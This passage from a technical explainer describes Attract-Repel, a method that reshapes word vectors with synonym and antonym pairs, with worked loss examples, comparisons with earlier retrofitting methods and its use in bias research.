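# Attract-Repel: reshaping word vectors with synonym and antonym pairs, and its use for debiasing

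## Word vectors and why opposites end up close together

Attract-Repel is an algorithm that edits word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words in many language-processing programs. Mrkšić, Vulić and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* to pull the vectors of synonyms together and push the vectors of antonyms apart, using word pairs from thesaurus-like databases. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) used it with word pairs based on stereotypes about gender and migrants to weaken or strengthen those stereotypes in the vectors.

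### Learning vectors from text

Word vectors, also called embeddings, are based on the distributional hypothesis, the assumption that words with similar or related meanings appear in similar contexts. A program goes through a large body of text, without being given definitions, and adjusts each word's numbers, often 300 of them, until they reflect the words that tend to appear near it.

The best-known way of doing this is the skip-gram model of word2vec, which Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, trained to predict the words near a given word. Number the words of a text $x_1$ to $x_N$. Training then raises, as far as it can, the log probability that the model gives to each word's neighbours, averaged over the whole text:

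$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\sum_{0<|k|\le m}\log P(x_{i+k}\mid x_i),$$

where $m$ is the number of neighbours that count on each side. Computing this exactly means summing over the whole vocabulary at every step, so Mikolov and colleagues substituted an easier task called negative sampling. The model has to give a high score to a word that really did stand near $x_i$, and low scores to a handful of words drawn at random. The score is a dot product: multiply the matching numbers of two vectors and add up the results. Each word has one vector for its role as the centre word and a second for its role as a neighbour. If two words keep the same neighbours, their centre vectors must score well against the same set of neighbour vectors, and training moves them into the same region.

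GloVe, which produced the English vectors that Mrkšić and colleagues started from in 2017, also learns from co-occurrence in large corpora. Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues developed fastText from skip-gram in *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information* (2016). A word's fastText vector is the sum of vectors for the strings of three to six characters inside it, plus one for the whole word. The vector for "where", for example, includes those for "whe", "her" and "ere". A word that never occurred in training still gets a vector from its parts.

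All three methods produce static vectors, meaning each word has one vector whatever the sentence. *Bank* has the same vector in "river bank" as in a sentence about withdrawing money. *Tracing the Evolution of Word Embedding Techniques in Natural Language Processing* (2026) identifies this as the main limitation fastText inherited. Language models now dominate the field, but static vectors are still used where models must be small and fast, according to *What Does Each Part of Speech Need?* (Xue, Wei and colleagues, 2026). They also serve as a control in research on language models. In *World Properties without World Models* (2026), static vectors alone were enough for much of the decoding of places, dates and emotions that other researchers had taken as evidence of an internal model of the world.

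### Cosine similarity, and a toy example

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at a right angle and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Their lengths do not affect it, so a common word and a rare one can have a cosine of 1 even if their vectors differ in length. For vectors of length 1, the cosine is the dot product.

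Suppose, in an invented miniature, that a word's vector is just a count of how often it appears beside three other words.

| | hotel | ticket | mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| cheap | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| expensive | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| costly | 0 | 3 | 4 |

Each of these vectors has length 5. The cosine of *cheap* and *expensive* is (3×4 + 4×3 + 0×0) / (5×5) = 24/25, or 0.96. The cosine of *expensive* and *costly*, which mean nearly the same, is 9/25, or 0.36. People book both cheap and expensive hotels, and they speak of costly mistakes but seldom of expensive ones. The counts record only which words occur together, and no column records whether two words have opposite meanings.

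Trained vectors have the same fault as the miniature, though it is less extreme. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) lists the nearest neighbours of some English words in GloVe. The five nearest to *expensive* were *pricey*, *cheaper*, *costly*, *overpriced* and *inexpensive*. Two of these, *cheaper* and *inexpensive*, are opposite in meaning to *expensive*. The five nearest to *east* were *west*, *north*, *south*, *southeast* and *northeast*.

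*Computing Lexical Contrast* (2013) compared each of 1,358 pairs of opposites with a synonym pair that shared one of its words (*agitation* and *calmness* against *agitation* and *ferment*) and a random pair of similar frequency. The average similarity of contexts was 0.064 for opposites, 0.056 for synonyms and 0.036 for random pairs. The difference between opposites and synonyms was small but statistically significant. Opposites also appeared within five words of each other more often than synonyms did, as in phrases like "from X to Y" and "either X or Y". The similarity measure predates word2vec, so the figures describe the text rather than any particular set of trained vectors. Scores also varied more within each group than the averages differed between groups, so a high score is very little help in identifying which kind of pair it belongs to.

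*Intuitive Contrasting Map for Antonym Embeddings* (2020) reports that ordinary word vectors hold information that can separate synonyms from antonyms. If so, much of the problem lies in cosine similarity, which reduces everything the vectors hold to one number. Programs that look up a word's nearest neighbours rely on that number.

### What goes wrong in a working system

The people who built these methods cared about opposites because they were building dialogue systems. In such a system, a dialogue state tracker works out what a user has asked for, such as a cheap restaurant in the north of town. It can handle varied wording by treating every word within a certain distance of "expensive" as a synonym. With the GloVe neighbours above, a user who asked for a cheaper restaurant could be shown expensive ones.

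In *Neural Belief Tracker*, Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016) measured how much the choice of vectors matters. They trained the same tracker on conversations about restaurants in Cambridge, once with random vectors, once with GloVe, and once with Paragram-SL999, a version of GloVe adjusted to bring paraphrases together. The score was the percentage of turns at which the tracker got all of the user's search criteria right.

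| Vectors | Spoken dialogues (DSTC2) | Typed dialogues (WOZ 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 64.2 | 81.2 |
| GloVe | 69.0 | 80.1 |
| Paragram-SL999 | 73.4 | 84.2 |

On the typed dialogues, GloVe vectors, which are learned from a huge amount of text, did no better than random vectors. Mrkšić and colleagues believe this is because GloVe places words such as *north* and *south* close together, which cancels the benefit of its useful knowledge. That is plausible, but the experiment does not separate this effect from other possible causes. Paragram-SL999 was built from paraphrase pairs, with no list of antonyms, so its better results cannot come from pushing known opposites apart. GloVe also clearly helped on the spoken dialogues, even though it places opposites close together.

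### Similarity and association

Antonyms are the clearest case of a wider problem, the confusion of similarity with association. A car is similar to a bike, since both have wheels and carry people, but it is only associated with petrol. Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014) used this example in *SimLex-999* to argue that researchers had been testing word vectors against the wrong human judgements.

They mainly criticized WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs that people had scored from 0 to 10. The instructions asked for "similarity" but defined the top of the scale as very closely related, and told raters to count antonyms as similar. In line with these instructions, raters scored *coffee* and *cup* higher than *car* and *train*. Word vectors that place *hot* beside *cold* score higher on such a test for doing so.

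SimLex-999 measures similarity rather than relatedness. Hill and colleagues had 500 people in the United States rate 999 pairs (666 of nouns, 222 of verbs and 111 of adjectives) on a scale from 0 to 6. They explained similarity through synonyms such as *cup* and *mug*, and warned that *car* and *tyre* are related but not similar. They drew 900 of the pairs from a database of free associations, in which people had written down the first word a cue brought to mind, so that most pairs would be associated to some degree but only some would be similar. Raters applied the distinction fairly consistently, with an average correlation between two raters of 0.67, compared with 0.61 for WordSim-353.

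Researchers score vectors on both datasets by ranking the word pairs by cosine and correlating that ranking with the human one. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. Xue and colleagues trained new skip-gram vectors on a Wikipedia dump from November 2025. With 100 dimensions and five words of context on each side, the vectors scored 0.713 on noun pairs from WordSim-353 and 0.393 on the nouns of SimLex-999. With one word of context on each side, the scores were 0.677 and 0.427. A smaller window thus captures similarity a little better and association somewhat worse, though Hill and colleagues had found no evidence of such an effect in the models they tested. The gap between the two scores is far too wide to close by changing the window.

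Newer models do better at this without any word lists. In *One Word Is Not Enough*, Ranjan (2025) gives published SimLex-999 scores of 0.37 to 0.48 for static vectors. Ranjan got scores of up to 0.69 from commercial text-embedding models, which are built to represent whole sentences, by placing a short prompt such as "Represent the semantic concept:" before each word.

### Repairing the vectors with word lists

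A reference work can identify which neighbours are opposites when text alone does not. Mrkšić and colleagues use the term semantic specialisation for refining trained vectors to fit such a resource. Some other methods feed the same knowledge into the original training, which means going through the whole corpus again. Specialisation afterwards needs only the finished vectors and a list of pairs, and it takes little computation. Counter-fitting, the direct forerunner of Attract-Repel, took under two minutes on a laptop.

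Three resources supply most of the pairs:

- **The Paraphrase Database (PPDB)** contains paraphrases that software extracted from texts aligned with their translations. It comes in several sizes, and the larger ones hold more pairs but also a larger share of false synonyms. Version 2.0 labels the relation between the two words, so that "equivalence" can stand for synonymy and "exclusion" for antonymy.
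- **WordNet** is a dictionary-like database that people compiled by hand. It groups words of close meaning into sets and records which words are opposites.
- **BabelNet** links WordNet to Wikipedia automatically and covers 271 languages.

For English, Mrkšić and colleagues took about 640,000 synonym pairs from PPDB but only about 5,000 antonym pairs from BabelNet. Other resources also list few antonyms. *Computing Lexical Contrast* found that WordNet lacked more than 90 percent of the contrasting pairs in practice questions for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test.

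Attract-Repel treats synonyms as attract pairs and antonyms as repel pairs. It adjusts the vectors to reduce a loss that also penalises movement away from their original positions. Whether this improves the vectors depends on their purpose. Writing about counter-fitting, Mrkšić and colleagues said they did not expect vectors tuned for similarity to measure relatedness better.

The pairs need not be real synonyms or antonyms. In practice, a repel pair is any two words that somebody wants further apart. For their restaurant system, Mrkšić and colleagues entered *Chinese* and *Indian* as antonyms, because a user who wants one kind of food does not want the other and the system had to keep them apart.

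### Stereotypes arrive by the same route

Word vectors trained on co-occurrence also pick up the social habits of the people who wrote the text. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) examined word2vec vectors trained on Google News. Subtracting the vector for *woman* from the one for *man* gives roughly the same result as subtracting *queen* from *king*, so simple arithmetic can complete "man is to king as woman is to" with *queen*. The same arithmetic completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with *homemaker*.

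Word vectors reflect the contexts that words share, not only which words appear side by side. The phrase "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", presumably because writers mention a nurse's sex mostly when it is unexpected, so a count of adjacent words would link *nurse* with men. In the vectors, however, *nurse* is closer to *woman* than to *man*. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to training that uses indirect evidence as well as adjacent words. Shared contexts also place *cheap* and *expensive* close together.

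The unwanted closeness of *she* and *housekeeper* is therefore the same kind of problem as the unwanted closeness of *cheap* and *expensive* in a restaurant system, and the same tool can be tried on both. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues used Attract-Repel to move the words in stereotypical pairs, such as *she* and *housekeeper*, further apart, and to move the words in pairs that run against the stereotype, such as *she* and *analyst* or *he* and *housekeeper*, closer together. Swapping the two lists strengthens the stereotype, which they called overbiasing. They needed both more and less biased vectors to test whether the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), a bias score computed from the vectors, rises and falls with the unfairness of the systems that use them.

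## The Attract-Repel objective, term by term

Attract-Repel works through its lists of attract and repel pairs in small batches. For each batch it computes a loss, a number that is high when synonyms are too far apart or antonyms too close together, and then shifts the vectors slightly to lower it. Mrkšić and colleagues chose batches of 50 attract pairs and 50 repel pairs, so each step involves up to 200 different words. Words on neither list keep their original vectors.

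The loss compares each pair with other words in the same batch. The two words of an attract pair should be closer to each other, by a set margin, than to any other word in the batch. The two words of a repel pair should be at least as far from each other as from any other word in the batch. Counter-fitting scores each pair only by the distance between its two words.

### Choosing the negative examples

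Each pair has a left vector $x_l$ and a right vector $x_r$. Each vector has a negative example, $t_l$ for $x_l$ and $t_r$ for $x_r$, which is the vector of another word in the batch. For an attract pair, $t_l$ is the vector closest to $x_l$ by cosine and $t_r$ the closest to $x_r$, excluding the pair itself. For a repel pair, $t_l$ and $t_r$ are the vectors furthest from $x_l$ and $x_r$.

These are the hardest comparisons in the batch. If *cheap* is closer to *affordable* than to the nearest of the other 198 words, it is closer to *affordable* than to any of them.

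In the original version, the candidates for negative examples include words from both kinds of pair, so *north*, from a repel pair, can be the negative example of *cheap*, from an attract pair. *Specialising Word Vectors for Lexical Entailment* (Vulić and Mrkšić, 2017) restates the objective in looser wording before extending it. It takes negative examples from the attract batch "or" the repel batch, which could mean that each pair's negative examples come only from its own batch. With 50 pairs of each kind, that reading leaves 98 candidates instead of 198 and makes the comparisons a little easier to pass.

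The selection does not check that a negative example for an attract pair is unrelated to the word. If a batch contains both *cheap*–*affordable* and *cheap*–*inexpensive*, then *inexpensive* may well be the closest other word to *cheap*, and the *cheap*–*affordable* pair will push it away while its own pair pulls it in. This is rare with long lists. Vulić and Mrkšić had 1,023,082 synonym pairs, an average of 11.7 synonyms per word, and used batches of 128. If the batches are random, a word with 12 synonyms that appears in one attract pair has roughly one chance in 700 of appearing in another pair of the same batch. Synonyms that arrive in separate pairs, such as *cheap*–*affordable* and *inexpensive*–*economical*, add somewhat to the risk. The conflict is more likely with a short list that reuses the same few words, as lists of stereotypes do.

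### The attract term

With the negative examples in place, the loss for the attract pairs is

$$\mathrm{Att}=\sum_{i=1}^{k_1}\Big[\tau\big(\delta_{att}+\cos(x_l^i,t_l^i)-\cos(x_l^i,x_r^i)\big)+\tau\big(\delta_{att}+\cos(x_r^i,t_r^i)-\cos(x_l^i,x_r^i)\big)\Big].$$

Here $k_1$ is the number of attract pairs in the batch, $i$ indexes them, and $\delta_{att}$ is the attract margin. The function $\tau(z)=\max(0,z)$, known as a hinge, keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero.

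Inside the left-hand hinge, the similarity of the left word to its negative example counts against the pair and the similarity of the two synonyms counts in its favour. The hinge gives zero once

$$\cos(x_l,x_r)\ \ge\ \cos(x_l,t_l)+\delta_{att}.$$

The right-hand hinge applies the same test to the other word in the pair. Both hinges are necessary because a word can be too close to *affordable* without being close to *cheap*.

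Because of the hinge, a synonym pair that passes both tests adds nothing to the loss and does not move the vectors. If it fails, it adds the amount by which it falls short. Without the hinge, the loss would keep falling as synonyms moved closer, and every pair would keep moving throughout training.

Mrkšić and colleagues set a strict attract margin of 0.6. Since a cosine cannot exceed 1, even two identical vectors produce a loss unless the closest other word in the batch has a cosine of 0.4 or less with them, which is an angle of at least 66.4°. If the closest other word is at a right angle, the synonyms need a cosine of only 0.6, so they can be up to 53° apart.

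### The repel term

For repel pairs the signs change places:

$$\mathrm{Rep}=\sum_{i=1}^{k_2}\Big[\tau\big(\delta_{rep}+\cos(x_l^i,x_r^i)-\cos(x_l^i,t_l^i)\big)+\tau\big(\delta_{rep}+\cos(x_l^i,x_r^i)-\cos(x_r^i,t_r^i)\big)\Big].$$

There are $k_2$ repel pairs, and the repel margin is $\delta_{rep}$. Similarity between the antonyms now raises the loss, and similarity between a word and its negative example lowers it.

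The chosen repel margin is 0. Even so, the loss reaches zero only when an antonym is at least as far away as the negative example, which is the furthest word in the batch. A positive margin would require the antonym to be further away still, but neither setting requires a cosine of −1.

As a rough calculation, suppose the other 198 words in a batch pointed in random directions in 300 dimensions. Cosines between random directions would average 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.058, so the closest of the 198 words would typically have a cosine of about 0.16 and the furthest about −0.16. An attract pair would then have zero loss at an angle of about 41° or less, and a repel pair at about 99° or more. Trained word vectors are less evenly distributed, and the thresholds shift whenever the vectors move. Still, the repel term will probably stop pushing antonyms apart well before they point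 in opposite directions.

### Dot products and vector length

Mrkšić and colleagues write these terms with dot products, while Vulić and Mrkšić use cosines, as in the formulas above. Dot products and cosines are equal for vectors of length 1.

The dot product and the cosine differ when the vectors don't have length 1. The dot product of two vectors of length 2 is four times their cosine, so a margin of 0.6 on the dot product amounts to a margin of only 0.15 on the cosine. Training could also reduce the loss of a pair that is already closer than its negative examples by lengthening the vectors without changing their angles. Since programs usually compare words by cosine, this would lower the loss without improving the vectors. The cosine form prevents this and is safer to work from.

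It also leaves length free to carry other information, which is what Vulić and Mrkšić wanted. Their method, LEAR, records which of two words is the more general, as *animal* is more general than *dog*. They feed such pairs into the attract term, so that the angle between the words becomes small, and add a further term that makes the vector of the general word longer. In the version they used for their table of lengths, that term is

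$$\frac{\|x\|-\|y\|}{\|x\|+\|y\|}$$

for a specific word $x$ and a general word $y$, summed over the pairs in the batch. It falls as $y$ becomes longer relative to $x$. After training, the vector for *terrier* had a length of 0.87, *dog* 2.64, *mammal* 8.57 and *animal* 11.91. Choosing the longer vector as the more general word gave the right answer for up to 96 percent of 1,337 test pairs. The attract and repel terms had arranged the directions of the same vectors without disturbing this order.

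### One batch by hand

A batch with one attract pair, *cheap* and *affordable*, and one repel pair, *north* and *south*, is small enough to work through by hand. The four vectors have length 1 and lie in a plane, with *cheap* at 0°, *affordable* at 40°, *north* at 100° and *south* at 110°. The opposites start very close together, as they do in the GloVe vectors.

| Cosine | affordable | north | south |
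|---|---|---|---|
| cheap | 0.766 | −0.174 | −0.342 |
| affordable | | 0.500 | 0.342 |
| north | | | 0.985 |

For the attract pair, the closest other word to *cheap* is *north*, at −0.174, and the closest other word to *affordable* is also *north*, at 0.500. With a margin of 0.6, the two hinges give

- for *cheap*: 0.6 − 0.174 − 0.766 = −0.340, which the hinge turns into 0;
- for *affordable*: 0.6 + 0.500 − 0.766 = 0.334.

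The attract loss is therefore 0.334. *Cheap* passes easily. *Affordable* is closer to *cheap* than to *north*, but not by enough.

For the repel pair, *cheap* is the furthest word from both *north* and *south*. With a margin of 0, the hinges give

- for *north*: 0.985 + 0.174 = 1.158 (from unrounded cosines);
- for *south*: 0.985 + 0.342 = 1.327.

The repel loss is 2.485, and the batch total is 2.819 before adding a penalty too small to change it at three decimal places.

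### Which vectors move, and where

Each nonzero hinge term moves the vectors of both words in the pair and of the negative example. If an attract comparison fails, the synonyms move towards each other, while the word under comparison and its negative example move apart. If a repel comparison fails, the antonyms move apart, while the word under comparison and its negative example move towards each other.

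The strength of each pull depends on the angle. For two vectors $u$ and $v$ of length 1, the slope of their cosine with respect to $u$ is

$$\frac{\partial\cos(u,v)}{\partial u}=v-\cos(u,v)\,u,$$

a vector at right angles to $u$ whose length is the sine of the angle between $u$ and $v$. The pull is strongest at 90° and fades to nothing as the vectors come to point the same way. At 10°, where *north* and *south* begin, it is about a sixth of its maximum. The hinge makes no adjustment for this, since its slope is the same for a narrow failure as for a wide one.

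Three comparisons fail in the example, and they pull as follows:

- *Affordable* against *north*: *cheap* and *affordable* move together, and *affordable* and *north* move apart.
- *North* against *cheap*: *north* and *south* move apart, and *north* and *cheap* move together.
- *South* against *cheap*: *north* and *south* move apart, and *south* and *cheap* move together.

The pulls on *cheap* add up to sin 40° + sin 100° + sin 110° = 2.567, all towards larger angles. *Affordable*, *north* and *south* have net pulls of 1.509, 0.466 and 0.592 towards smaller angles. Suppose each step turns every vector by a tenth of its net pull, in radians. The table shows three such steps, with new negative examples chosen each time.

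| Steps taken | cheap | affordable | north | south | Angle between north and south | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0° | 40.0° | 100.0° | 110.0° | 10.0° | 2.819 |
| 1 | 14.7° | 31.4° | 97.3° | 106.6° | 9.3° | 1.928 |
| 2 | 27.8° | 24.5° | 95.0° | 102.7° | 7.7° | 1.445 |
| 3 | 27.8° | 35.5° | 88.1° | 98.7° | 10.6° | 1.464 |

The first step cuts the loss by almost a third but leaves the antonyms *north* and *south* closer together than before. The repel loss falls because *cheap* moves towards both words, so the furthest word in the batch is no longer as far away. The repel pair alone would widen the angle between *north* and *south* from 10° to 14.2° in that step. But *north* is also the negative example for *affordable*, and the push away from *affordable* turns it 5° back towards *south*.

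After the second step, *cheap* and *affordable* are close enough to pass both their comparisons, so they no longer push *north* away. *Affordable* has also replaced *cheap* as the furthest word from both antonyms. The third step therefore moves *north* and *south* further apart but draws *affordable* towards them. This separates the attract pair again, and the total loss rises slightly.

This example exaggerates the collisions because it has only four words in a plane. A vector in a plane can turn in only two directions, and with two candidates, the same word is repeatedly chosen as a negative example. Vectors with 300 numbers have many more directions to separate in, and a full batch has many more candidates. Even the four words in the plane can reach a loss of zero when *cheap* and *affordable* point the same way and *north* and *south* point in opposite directions at right angles to them.

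The example shows that the repel loss can fall without antonyms moving apart, because it measures their distance relative to other words, which are moving too. The example also shows that words can move for reasons unrelated to their meaning. *Cheap* turned towards *north* and *south* only because they were in the same batch. In real training, each batch gets one update before the next. If the batches keep changing, a word's negative examples change too, while its synonyms and antonyms stay the same, so the accidental pulls should partly cancel out over time.

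### The penalty for moving

The third term of the loss charges each word for its distance from its starting point:

$$\mathrm{Reg}=\lambda_{reg}\sum_{x\in V}\|\hat{x}-x\|_2.$$

$V$ is the set of words in the batch, $\hat{x}$ is a word's original vector, $x$ is its current one, and $\lambda_{reg}$ is the weight of the penalty. The double bars stand for straight-line distance. The full loss is Att + Rep + Reg.

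This term is meant to preserve what the vectors learned from text wherever it does not conflict with the word lists, but at the chosen weight of $10^{-9}$ it can do very little. Two vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart, so a batch of 200 such words can add at most 0.0000004 to the loss, whereas the single failing comparison in the attract pair above added 0.334. The penalty pulls a vector toward its original position with a strength of $10^{-9}$, while *cheap* and *affordable* attract each other with a strength of 0.64, several hundred million times as much.

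The vector lengths in LEAR also suggest that the penalty does little to hold vectors near their starting points. Vulić and Mrkšić used the same weight, and their vectors ended up with lengths from 0.60 for *laptop* to 23.55 for *object*.

Both papers call this term L2 regularisation, which usually squares the distance, but they print the distance unsquared. Without squaring, the pull towards the starting point is equally strong however far a vector has moved, whereas squaring makes the pull grow with distance. For vectors of length 1, squaring would raise the pull to $4\times10^{-9}$ at most, so the choice makes no practical difference at this weight. It would matter to someone who raised the weight to keep the vectors closer to their original positions.

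The preservation must come mainly from other parts of the procedure. Words outside the synonym and antonym lists do not move, pairs that already satisfy their margins contribute no gradient, and training is short.

### AdaGrad and the five epochs

To turn slopes into movements, Mrkšić and colleagues used AdaGrad, a standard method that gives every number in every vector its own step size. If $g$ is the slope of the loss with respect to one such number $w$, the update is

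$$w\leftarrow w-\frac{\eta\,g}{\sqrt{G}},$$

where $\eta$ is a base step size and $G$ is the sum of the squares of all the slopes that this number has had so far, including the current one. The minus sign makes the number move downhill.

With a steady slope, the second step is 71 percent as long as the first, the fourth is half as long and the hundredth is a tenth as long. A word that appears in many pairs therefore takes ever smaller steps, while a rare word still takes large ones. The size of the first slope hardly matters. If $G$ starts at zero, slopes of 0.5 and 2.5 produce the same first step, because each is divided by itself. The plain steps in the table above therefore show the pulls correctly, but not the distances AdaGrad would cover.

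This scaling usually does not make the tiny penalty matter. AdaGrad can turn a very small slope into a full-sized step, but only for numbers that have never had a larger slope. A word that has moved away from its starting point has normally done so because a comparison failed, and the large slopes from that failure stay in $G$, so the penalty's steps stay small. If a word has not moved, its penalty is zero.

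Training runs for five epochs, or passes through the lists, so each pair is used only five times, though its words also move as members of other pairs and as negative examples. In the English lists, about 640,000 synonym pairs fill 12,800 batches of 50, while about 5,000 antonym pairs fill only 100. If each pair comes up once per epoch, the great majority of updates contain no antonym pairs.

Mrkšić and colleagues did not use early stopping, the common practice of ending training when the score on a separate test set stops improving. The procedure can therefore run on a language without human ratings of word pairs. Mrkšić's released code can print SimLex-999 scores after every epoch, so a user working in English can still watch for a decline. The code reads the starting vectors, the two lists and all the settings from one configuration file, so the thesaurus pairs are easy to replace.

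### How the settings were chosen

Mrkšić and colleagues chose the main settings by grid search, trying combinations of values and keeping the one that scored best on WordSim-353.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Attract margin | 0.6 |
| Repel margin | 0.0 |
| Weight of the penalty | $10^{-9}$ |
| Pairs per batch | 50 attract, 50 repel |

WordSim-353 is an odd test to tune on. As Hill and colleagues had complained, its raters scored association as well as similarity, and their instructions told them to count antonyms as similar. Using it kept SimLex-999 free for the final evaluation, which is good practice. But pushing antonyms further apart can hardly improve scores on a test that counts them as similar, so tuning on it may have favoured a repel margin of 0 over a larger one.

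Besides affecting speed, a larger batch makes both kinds of comparison harder because it contains closer and further negative examples. The effect is probably modest: for random directions in 300 dimensions, going from 50 to 128 pairs of each kind moves the furthest word from about 99° to about 100°. Vulić and Mrkšić made this change for faster convergence and kept the margins and the penalty as they were, without tuning them. They applied the settings to four sets of English vectors, and all four beat the best earlier scores on three tests of whether one word is a kind of another, so the settings evidently do not depend on one particular set of starting vectors. It is harder to tell how much the settings contributed to the scores, since LEAR also had its own term for vector length and more than 1.5 million extra word pairs.

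## How it differs from earlier methods, and how well it works

Mrkšić and colleagues built Attract-Repel on ideas from three earlier methods: retrofitting, Paragram and counter-fitting. All three take trained word vectors and a list of related words, and pull synonyms together. They differ in when they stop pulling, and only counter-fitting also pushes antonyms apart.

### Retrofitting and Paragram

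Retrofitting is the simplest of them, and later papers often use its name for the whole family. Faruqui, Dodge and colleagues (2014), in *Retrofitting Word Vectors to Semantic Lexicons*, treated a thesaurus as a network with a link between each pair of related words. They then looked for the vectors that minimise

$$\sum_{i} a_i\,\|\hat x_i-x_i\|^2\;+\;\sum_{i}\sum_{k\in L(i)} b_{ik}\,\|x_k-x_i\|^2.$$

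Here $\hat x_i$ is the original vector of word $i$, $x_i$ is its new vector and $L(i)$ is the set of words linked to it. The weight $a_i$ controls how strongly the word is held near its original vector, and $b_{ik}$ controls how strongly it is pulled towards neighbour $k$ in the thesaurus. Faruqui and colleagues set every $a_i$ to 1 and every $b_{ik}$ to 1 divided by the number of links word $i$ has. With those weights, repeatedly moving each word to the midpoint between its original vector and the average of its neighbours gives the solution. Ten rounds are enough in practice, and a thesaurus of 100,000 words takes about five seconds.

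Two words linked only to each other end up a third as far apart as they began. *Cheap* and *affordable*, which were 40° apart in the worked example, would end up about 14° apart, regardless of where the other words were.

Retrofitting has no term for antonyms, and making the weight $b_{ik}$ negative would not provide a usable one. For two words linked only to each other, the loss would keep falling without limit as they moved apart. Counter-fitting and Attract-Repel avoid this with a hinge loss, which stops falling once the words are far enough apart.

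Faruqui and colleagues found that links from the Paraphrase Database raised the accuracy of GloVe vectors on 80 synonym questions from the TOEFL, an English test for foreign students, from 89.7 to 94.8 percent. Accuracy at telling positive from negative film reviews rose from 79.6 to 81.2 percent. But the edit can evidently damage information the vectors had gained from text. WordNet synonyms cut the score on grammatical analogies, such as matching *walking* with *walked*, from 67.0 to 54.6. Faruqui and colleagues attribute this drop to the fact that the task depends on grammar, while WordNet adds information about meaning.

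Attract-Repel's attract term comes almost unchanged from Paragram. Wieting, Bansal and colleagues (2015), in *From Paraphrase Database to Compositional Paraphrase Model and Back*, used the same two hinges per pair, with the closest other word in the batch as the negative example and a margin of 1. They also tried a simpler loss, the squared distance between the two paraphrases, but got much worse results. Setting every vector to zero trivially minimizes that loss. With negative examples, each hinge would still add the full margin to the loss if every vector were zero.

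Wieting and colleagues also addressed a weakness that Attract-Repel shares: a word chosen as a negative example can be a synonym. They excluded from the negative examples any word that the Paraphrase Database paired with the word being compared. For 25-dimensional vectors, this raised the correlation with SimLex-999 from 0.56 to 0.58. The small gain is consistent with the earlier estimate that these collisions are rare when the list is long. Both versions beat ordinary 1,000-dimensional skip-gram vectors, which scored 0.38.

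### A fixed threshold or a comparison

Counter-fitting brought antonyms into the procedure. Its attract term, in the notation of the previous section, is

$$\sum_{(x_l,x_r)\in S}\tau\big(\delta_{syn}-\cos(x_l,x_r)\big),$$

where $S$ is the list of synonym pairs and $\delta_{syn}$ is the similarity that a pair has to reach. In their 2016 experiments, Mrkšić and colleagues asked for a cosine distance of zero between synonyms, which amounts to a threshold of 1. The repel term mirrors this one and falls to zero once two antonyms are at a right angle.

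No other word appears in either term. In the earlier example, *cheap* and *affordable* have a cosine of 0.766. Suppose the closest other word to *cheap* in the batch is *flights*, which is associated with *cheap* but not similar to it. To show the difference between the methods, the table gives the loss for *cheap* and *affordable* in two invented situations, counting only the hinge for *cheap* for Attract-Repel.

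| Cosine of *cheap* and *flights* | Counter-fitting, threshold 1 | Counter-fitting, threshold 0.7 | Attract-Repel, margin 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.234 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.234 | 0 | 0.634 |

With a threshold of 1, counter-fitting pulls *affordable* and *cheap* together equally hard in both rows, even though in the top row *affordable* is already much closer to *cheap* than *flights* is. With a threshold of 0.7, it doesn't move the pair in either row, even though in the bottom row *flights* is closer to *cheap* than *affordable* is. No single threshold works for both crowded and empty regions. Attract-Repel doesn't move the pair in the top row, but in the bottom row it pulls *affordable* towards *cheap* and pushes *flights* away.

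Counter-fitting has no term in its objective that separates *cheap* from *flights*, because no list of antonyms would pair them. Attract-Repel can push them apart, but only when *flights* is in the same batch as *cheap*, which requires *flights* to be in a synonym or antonym pair of its own. A word in no pair can remain closer to *cheap* than any synonym of *cheap* is.

### Keeping what the vectors had learned

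The two methods also preserve the original vectors differently. Counter-fitting adds the term

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j\in N(i)}\tau\big(d(x_i,x_j)-d(\hat x_i,\hat x_j)\big),$$

where $d$ is 1 minus the cosine, hats mark original vectors and $N(i)$ is the set of words that originally lay within a distance of 0.2 from word $i$, meaning a cosine of at least 0.8. The term penalises old neighbours for drifting apart. It costs nothing for a whole neighbourhood to move together, whereas Attract-Repel's penalty ties each word to its own starting point.

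Because the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, a word that appears in no pair can still move when a neighbour from a listed pair moves. Mrkšić and colleagues examined 17 word pairs whose similarity the original vectors had ranked far too high or too low. Counter-fitting corrected eight of them, including five that were in neither the synonym nor the antonym list, so its effects reached beyond the listed pairs. The neighbours of *east* changed from other compass directions to *eastward*, *eastern* and *easterly*.

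A disadvantage is having to choose the size of the neighbourhood. Mrkšić and colleagues called this setting opaque in 2017 and cited its removal as an advantage of Attract-Repel, though in 2016 they had found little difference between values from 0.2 to 0.4.

Mrkšić et al. credited Attract-Repel's better results to both the comparisons with negative examples and the new penalty. The penalty is an unlikely cause, since its weight of $10^{-9}$ gives it almost no effect. Some of the gain could instead come from dropping the neighbourhood term, which may have kept words from moving far enough. Testing this would require changing one part at a time, but the published comparison changes the whole method at once.

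### The similarity tests

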